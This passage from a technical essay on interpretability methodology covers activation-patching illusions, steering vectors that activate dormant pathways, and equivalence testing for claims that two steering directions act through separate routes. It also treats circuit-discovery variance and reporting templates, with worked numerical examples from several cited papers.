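Patching along either part alone would not change the output. For example, suppose a small network turns an input x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal normally passes through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch from x = 5 along the sum of the h₁ and h₂ directions, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, which is correct for x = 5, although h₃ has not changed.

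A steering vector needs only the dormant part, because the researcher chooses how much to add instead of copying the amount from another prompt. Adding 2 to h₂ also gives an output of 5. A difference-of-means vector would not include h₂, because h₂ never varies, but a vector trained to change the output could.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name task. To choose the right name, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and later heads read it. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find two directions that reverse this signal when patched, one inside the layer-8 MLP block and one in the stream after layer 8. The block has 3,072 internal activations but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected from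 its output. The figures below show the percentage by which each patch reduced the score difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

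For the stream, "connected" means readable by the queries of the three name-mover heads. The direction in the stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, but the direction in the MLP block did not. Patching the whole block slightly favored the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction inside the block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence that the block has learned anything about the task.

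They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it. Researchers usually add steering vectors there, but these vectors can still activate something dormant in a later layer.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to h₃ in the small network, the direction that plainly carries the signal. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

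The 20% figure depends on the vector's length. If we scale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output rises to 5, restoring the whole effect. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because its connected part points the same way, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part can point in many directions.

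More generally, Wu and colleagues argue that even a good representation will usually have a disconnected part, because different inputs naturally change activations along directions that later layers ignore. They also interpret the MLP patch result as a failure to find anything, since the patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. But Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in scores important because three components with shifts of that size would together reverse the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply return the answer it was trained on.

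The dispute is partly about what counts as the model's own structure. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a change of coordinates in the small network would make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They also consider whether GPT-2's MLP block contains two signals that normally cancel, in which case patching would leave one of them uncancelled. They think this is unlikely, but Wu and colleagues would consider it a real discovery about the network.

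The −8% matters most for a claim about ordinary use, because it shows that replacing the whole block's values with those from the other sentence does not shift the output toward the wrong name. The 46.7% shows the effect of pushing along one direction, not what the block contributes when the model processes a sentence.

### Activations outside their normal range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference of means, all moved activations away from the distribution that natural inputs produce. This shift can be harmless, such as when it doesn't affect later layers. But if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs, it undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism.

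Values that are individually normal can form an abnormal combination. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each gives (1, 1), which is outside. Blocking a mediator in a steered run also combines values from two runs, so it can produce an abnormal combination too.

Grant and colleagues also built an example in which a difference of means activates a hidden pathway. The network has four inputs and three units, and it chooses class A when the units add up to more than zero:

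R₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
R₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5),
R₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The two natural inputs in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates R₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates R₂. The two in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. R₃ is silent on all four. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either class B input changes the answer to A. We can extend the example to other strengths:

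| Strength | R₁, R₂, R₃ for (0, 0, 1, 0) | R₁, R₂, R₃ for (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.125, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

At strength 1, the natural difference, the vector acts on the first input only through the hidden pathway and on the second only through a unit that class A normally uses. At strength 2, half of the second input's score also comes from the hidden pathway.

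Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. After each intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see whether the answer had depended on them.

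The distance between an altered activation and the nearest natural one was a poor guide to whether an intervention succeeded legitimately. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded legitimately. Gradient descent also tended to find the planted pathways. On this task, when those pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successes from directions found by unrestricted search went mostly through the planted pathways.

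A better test examines later layers. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron's activation in natural runs with the same answer. They then held the neurons within those ranges during the intervention and measured how much of the answer's score margin was lost. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical natural margin. For differences of means at up to five times their natural size, the figure was at most 0.2%.

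This is reassuring about moderate steering on simple grammatical tasks. But the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, so it provides little evidence about pathways of that kind.

### An edit that the model computes from

Some interventions do change a value that the model later uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested this with a task where the correct answer at each step is known. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, and the rest is a hidden bit that also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, which update the hidden bit differently.

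One experiment edited the layer-12 activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, so that the activation represented the opposite bit while the written token stayed the same. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80% of test items under Q8 and 91% under D8, compared with about 2% for random or perpendicular edits of the same dimension. In a model trained only on final answers, the edit did no better than chance, even though a classifier could read the bit perfectly from the same token.

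The edit might still have supplied an answer instead of a state, so Shih and colleagues ran two controls. They first kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's answer matched the result of the actual move more often than the result of another move, by 57 percentage points under Q8 and 68 under D8. They then copied in an activation from another sequence whose own next bit conflicted with the result of the current move. The model followed the current move on 80% of items under Q8 and 90% under D8.

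The edited value reached the next prediction by different routes under the two sets of rules. Under Q8, one attention connection in layer 22 accounted for most of the effect. Removing it reduced the model's preference for the edited result by 94%, while removing any other candidate connection reduced it by at most 15%. Under D8, the same connection accounted for only 24%, and a set of four accounted for 68.7%.

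Removing one of those four, in layer 23, reduced the preference by only 0.07 on its own, but leaving it out of the set lowered the joint reduction from 0.53 to 0.27. A researcher who tested connections one at a time would find the Q8 route and miss most of the D8 route, even though the stored value takes up only one or two dimensions in both.

Even this experiment does not fully identify the route the model ordinarily uses. With the layer-22 connection removed and no edit applied, the Q8 model still predicted the correct next bit about 80% of the time, so it can apparently get the true state some other way, perhaps from the earlier moves. The connection is necessary for the edit to work, but probably not for most ordinary predictions.

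Shih and colleagues also tried conventional steering on Q8, using a vector built from attention-head outputs. It produced the intended next state on 64.3% of items, compared with 80% for the edit. At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the edited subspace, so the two interventions had similar effects but differed considerably at the point of injection. Later layers may have converted one into the other.

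### Steering far above natural size

Shih and colleagues then tested two language tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt had ten worked examples followed by a new word. They also made a shuffled version of each prompt by swapping answers among the examples. They built the steering vector from the average output of a few attention heads on correct prompts and added it at the last token of the shuffled prompts.

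They compared its effect on the right answer's score with the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into that token at the steering layer and every later layer. Setting that reference effect to 1, the results were:

| Change to the shuffled prompt's run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at every remaining layer | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation copied at the steering layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
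| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector reduced to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size they had almost no effect, and the natural activation itself also had almost none. So the vectors did not work by recreating the activation that correct examples produce at that layer.

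The result is narrower than the ratios suggest. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there. They also replaced only the last token's activation, so the task information could have been at other tokens. The vectors came from heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the researchers added them to the residual stream at layers 7 and 8. In an ordinary run, the model has not yet computed those heads' outputs at these earlier layers, so the natural change there may be a poor standard of comparison. But the researchers multiplied the heads' average output by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, so the push was far above natural size even when compared with that output.

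A further experiment suggests that later layers respond to the added vector itself. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared. Much of the effect survived only if they waited until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The vector may reach components that read from those heads, but at a strength they would not normally receive.

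### Several ways of raising the same variable

The consistency assumption requires a single well-defined version of each intervention, but "raising u" can describe many. A researcher can raise u by the natural amount or by 77 times as much. The vector for u can be computed from prompts alone, from prompts with answers, or from answers alone, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* compares these options. Most steering methods use the same strength at every token they change, but *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate strength for each token to match the activations that a written instruction produces.

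Each version can take a different route. For example, u and v may take separate routes at eight times their natural size but share one at natural size, or the reverse. An experiment on one version is evidence about the others only if the researcher has checked that the route stays the same.

### Checking a steering route against ordinary use

One check is to repeat the blocking experiment at several steering strengths, including ones no larger than the differences that occur without steering. To measure those differences, the researcher takes pairs of prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that does not, and compares the residual stream's projection onto u at the steering layer. They then steer at a quarter, half, and all of the measured difference, and at several multiples of it. The effect may be small at low strengths, so the outcome should be a continuous score.

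If blocking u's mediators removes the effect at eight times the natural size but not at the natural size, the strong vector has opened another route. If there is no measurable effect at the natural size, the blocking results apply only to strong steering. Even at the natural size, steering can use a route the model doesn't normally use, as in the earlier example, where R₃ became active at strength 1.

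Control vectors of the same length show whether the effect depends on direction as well as size. They should include a random vector, a vector for another task, and the natural change enlarged to the same length. A random vector alone is too weak a control, because Qwen responded at least as strongly to the other two controls as to its steering vector. The researcher should also block u's mediators while steering with the control vectors. If this removes the control vectors' effects too, those mediators may carry almost any large disturbance.

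The most direct check leaves out steering altogether. Let p be a prompt that produces the behaviour and q a matched prompt that does not. The researcher runs the model on p while holding u's mediators, S_u, at their values from q:

natural retention = [Y(p; S_u from q) − Y(q)] / [Y(p) − Y(q)].

These invented figures show three possible results:

| | Steering effect left after blocking S_u | Natural effect left after blocking S_u |
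|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour depends on u's route | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary behaviour partly depends on u's route | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Blocking shows no ordinary use of u's route | 0.06 | 0.98 |

A backup could also produce the result in the bottom row, so the researcher should repeat the run with likely backups frozen at their ordinary values on p. The researcher can also insert the values of S_u from p into a run on q to test whether those components can carry the natural signal by themselves.

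To claim that the model has two routes of its own, the researcher has to run these checks for both vectors, with prompts suited to each. The model might use a refusal route for questions about its own instructions but not for harmful requests. Testing only harmful requests would then wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use that route at all.

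## How much evidence a claim of separateness needs

To claim that two steering directions act through separate pathways, a researcher has to show that any overlap between the pathways is small, and failing to detect an overlap does not show this.

### Testing for a near-absence of overlap

Suppose a researcher steers with u while blocking v's mediators on 200 prompts. On average, 4% of u's effect disappears, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this overlap runs from −3.8 to 11.8 points. The overlap is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but an overlap of 11 points is also within the interval. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that such a result does not show that there is no difference.

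Equivalence testing shifts the burden of proof to the claim of separateness. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) sets out the standard procedure. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest overlap that would matter. Two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, then check whether the data rule out an overlap above the margin and one below minus the margin. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin. The negative side matters because blocking v's mediators could strengthen u's effect.

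| Prompts | Estimated overlap | Standard error | 90% interval | Inside a margin of 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4 | −2.6 to 10.6 | No |
| 800 | 4 | 2 | 0.7 to 7.3 | Yes |

An ordinary significance test would lead to the opposite conclusions, with the routes called separate after the small experiment and overlapping after the large one. With 800 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9, which excludes zero, so the overlap is now significant. The routes do overlap slightly, but by less than the researcher had decided would matter.

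A margin of 10 points is consistent with treating a retention above 0.9 as 1, but other purposes need other margins. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe across ten models with a margin of 0.03, twice a tolerance measured between its best layers. That margin reflects measurement precision, whereas Lakens bases the margin on the smallest effect of interest. A developer who plans to delete one refusal direction and rely on another should set the margin at the largest loss of refusals they could accept.

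The number of prompts needed depends on how close the true overlap is to the margin. In this example, an 80% chance of passing takes about 275 prompts if the true overlap is zero, 550 if it is 4 points and nearly 5,000 if it is 8 points. A claim of separate routes has to pass four of these tests, one for each retention in the definition. Since all four must pass, each can stay at the 5% level. But if the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of passing, the chance of passing all four is 41%.

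### Prompts, vectors and models

Testing more prompts gives a more precise answer only for the vectors tested. Another sample of training prompts would produce slightly different vectors, perhaps with a different overlap.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analyse the same problem for training runs. They compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. They calculated that two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of passing the test, and that an 80% chance would take about 12 runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

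We can adapt their variance formula to steering. Suppose a researcher builds K pairs of vectors from separate samples and tests each pair on its own N prompts. Then

variance of the average overlap = σ²/K + τ²/(K × N),

where σ is the standard deviation between pairs and τ is the standard deviation between prompts. If σ is 5 points and τ is 57, as in the example above, the standard errors are:

| Pairs of vectors | Prompts per pair | Standard error |
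|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 12,800 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 2.5 |

Ten pairs with 80 prompts each take as many runs as one pair with 800 prompts, but give less than half the standard error. With a single pair, the researcher can't estimate σ. Prompts are the right unit for a claim about two particular vectors, but a claim about a method of building vectors needs several pairs, and a claim about language models needs several models.

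Token positions are rarely independent observations. Cheng and colleagues scored about 40,000 positions for one refusal vector, but these came from only 358 responses, so any confidence interval should be computed by resampling whole responses.

Pooling models can also create patterns that no single model has. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits in five Pythia models. The correlation between a circuit's relative size and the share of its connections that appeared under every condition was 0.96 across the pooled models, but averaged 0.01 within individual models. Researchers should therefore report results for each model before combining them.

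### Choosing components and testing them on the same prompts

A researcher who scans many components and keeps those with the highest scores will overestimate their effects. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads carries any of v's effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will still average about 5 points.

This error can make routes look separate. If the heads in S_v scored well by luck, blocking them leaves u's effect intact. Testing on new prompts reveals the mistake, because blocking S_v leaves v's effect intact too. Trying 20 steering layers and reporting the one with the smallest overlap can also make routes look separate, and the remedy is again to test the chosen layer on new prompts.

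The simplest safeguard is to use separate prompts for building the vectors, choosing the mediators and running the final test. If the same prompts must be used for both choosing and testing, Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 144 heads, a 95% interval then extends about 3.6 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 2.

### Unstable ratios and misleading averages

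Retention divides by the steering effect, so it becomes unstable on prompts where steering does little. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a similar ratio, dividing the gap between a circuit's effect and the full model's effect by the full model's effect. On one sentence, the ratio was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections but about 80 for a larger circuit. Such extreme values usually occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero, not where the circuit was unusually poor.

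Two invented prompts show how to limit the problem:

| | Steering effect | Effect with v's mediators blocked | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.00 |

Blocking removes 0.2 units of the steering effect on each prompt. The average of the two retentions is −0.02, which suggests that u acts entirely through v's mediators. Dividing the average blocked effect by the average steering effect gives 0.92, a far more sensible estimate of retention.

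The researcher can also avoid dividing by the average steering effect. If that average is positive, the overlap is below 10% when the average of (loss − 0.1 × steering effect) is below zero, and above −10% when the average of (loss + 0.1 × steering effect) is above zero. The researcher can check both conditions with ordinary one-sided tests.

An average can also hide opposite results on different prompts. An average overlap of 4 points could come from 40 points on half the prompts and −32 on the other half. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 small's circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template, and that the groups shared almost no connections.

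When the outcome is a token score, differences between prompts are real variation, not measurement error, so a paper should report their spread along with the average for each template.

### Checking the results as they arrive

Researchers often look at results during an experiment and stop when they seem convincing. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this, because each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Asiaee's method, published in July 2026, uses a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% probability that they all contain the true average.

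For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends the following distance either side of the average after n observations:

√(log(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

Here δ is the total permitted error rate, such as 0.05. The values δ₁, δ₂ and so on add up to δ, so the total risk of error stays within δ however often the researcher checks the results. This protection requires more data. To estimate an average to within 0.05, the sequence needs about 4,200 prompts, while the corresponding method for a fixed sample needs 738. In Asiaee's experiments, a second version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simple sequence.

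In GPT-2's name task, restoring 13 attention heads recovered 97.2% of the normal behaviour on average. The adaptive version of the method established that recovery was at least 95% after 357 prompts, while the simple version had not done so after 2,000. Researchers can also use the method to concentrate on prompts or interventions where they expect failures, then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original population.

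The guarantee requires bounded scores, so Asiaee clips recovery to between 0 and 1. Clipping retention the same way would hide cases where blocking v's mediators strengthens u's effect, so a researcher should use a wider range for retention and rescale it.

The guarantee also applies only to the declared mix of inputs and interventions. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, one simplified version matched the original on 99.0% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. High recovery also doesn't show that the researcher chose the right components. Restoring three heads in GPT-2 recovered 96.4%, so the figure for all 13 is little evidence that the other ten matter. Asiaee describes this as solving estimation but not identification.

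### How circuits vary with method and data

Reasonable choices of method can change a circuit as much as sampling error does. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in the search for GPT-2's name circuit, including the metric, the method of removing connections and the comparison prompts, and took every option from a published implementation. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit was spread.

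Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in early layers (41% of circuits), and the next most common in late layers (28%). Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59%. Comparing circuits of equal size and looking only at which layers mattered most still left 27% disagreement.

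The circuit that researchers find also depends on the prompts they choose. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if this figure exceeds 80% over at least 100 resamples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

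But unstable circuits can still do the same job. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, and varied only how common the words were. In their largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by only 38.5% by this measure, yet each worked as well on the other's prompts as on its own. Connections found for only one band also improved accuracy on other bands, by 81% to 97% of the improvement on their own band. These circuits would fail the 80% test, but their differences are not evidence of separate mechanisms.

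Mahale disputes this interpretation for the name task, where different circuits succeeded on different examples. The circuits' agreement beyond chance was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Weak circuits may explain part of the low agreement, since a third of the circuits had only ten connections and the smallest were correct about half the time. But agreement was also low among the most accurate circuits, so the dispute remains open. Anyone who exchanges circuits between two steering vectors should therefore repeat the exchange with circuits from more than one search method.

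Makou and colleagues also checked that their method can detect separate routes when they exist. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling MLP blocks damaged only the recall. The circuits their method found for the two tasks overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same task. Connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other. An experiment on steering vectors needs a similar positive control, because a method that never finds separate routes can't show that two vectors share a route.

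The results also depended on how connections were removed. Connections found for one frequency band helped that band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than other bands. Replacing removed activations with zero instead of values from another prompt eliminated this advantage, but it also reduced the three largest models' performance almost to chance, which left little advantage to detect.

### An audit of stated assumptions

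In May 2026, Lin and Liu followed their ten-paper audit with a larger one, in which two people classified 30 interpretability papers. Neither person found a section dedicated to the assumptions behind a paper's causal claims, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one. They agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the categories may also have been unclear. The smaller audit is better evidence about what papers contain because it searched their main text, though only one person classified them.

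Mediation studies in medicine have similar gaps, despite a 25-item reporting guideline. According to *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies*, most studies drew a causal diagram but left out possible confounders, and most did not mention a protocol or registration for the mediation analysis.

Lin and Liu propose that an interpretability paper should:

1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim.
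2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List its assumptions in the main text, with the reasons for believing them.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes when it fails, or state what result would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

They acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should tell real tests apart from perfunctory checklists. The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet with boilerplate because it commits the researcher to a specific result.

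### A reporting template for two directions

This template applies the same idea to a claim that u and v act through separate routes. The entries are invented. The researcher should write everything except the results before running the final test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | These two vectors raise refusal through separate routes in this model |
| Outcome | Score of "I" minus score of "Sure" for the first word of the answer |
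| Steering | Both vectors added at layer 15, at the last prompt token, at natural size and at four times that size |
| Prompts | 800 harmful requests from eight templates, none used to build the vectors or choose the mediators |
| Mediators | All heads and MLP blocks after layer 15, plus the direct connection to the output, with the members of S_u and S_v listed |
| Indirect effects | Pure and total effects of every listed mediator, for both vectors, in units of the outcome |
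| Cross-blocking | Retention for both vectors with each set blocked, overall and by template |
| Margin | 10 percentage points, because a larger loss would make the second refusal route an unreliable backup |
| Controls | Other sets of the same size, an unrelated steering vector, frozen backups, and a case with known separate routes |
| Assumptions | The list of mediators is complete, and blocking does not disrupt the rest of the network |
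| Finding that would overturn the claim | With S_v blocked and backups frozen, u loses clearly more than 10% of its effect, or the same happens to v with S_u blocked |

If the researcher could only record the mediators, the report should also give the value of ρ at which each indirect effect disappears.

The cross-blocking results might then be:

| Experiment | Retention | 90% interval | Required range | Result |
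|---|---|---|---|---|
| u with S_u blocked | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Pass |
| u with S_v blocked | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.9 to 1.1 | Pass |
| v with S_v blocked | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Pass |
| v with S_u blocked | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.9 to 1.1 | Undecided |

The researcher should report the question as undecided. All four estimates are inside the required ranges, but up to 12% of v's effect could depend on u's mediators, so the results do not establish separate routes. They do not refute the claim either, because the interval for v also includes losses well below 10%. Adding prompts until the last interval fits the required range would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. Settling the question requires either a new experiment with a fixed number of prompts or a confidence sequence planned from the start.
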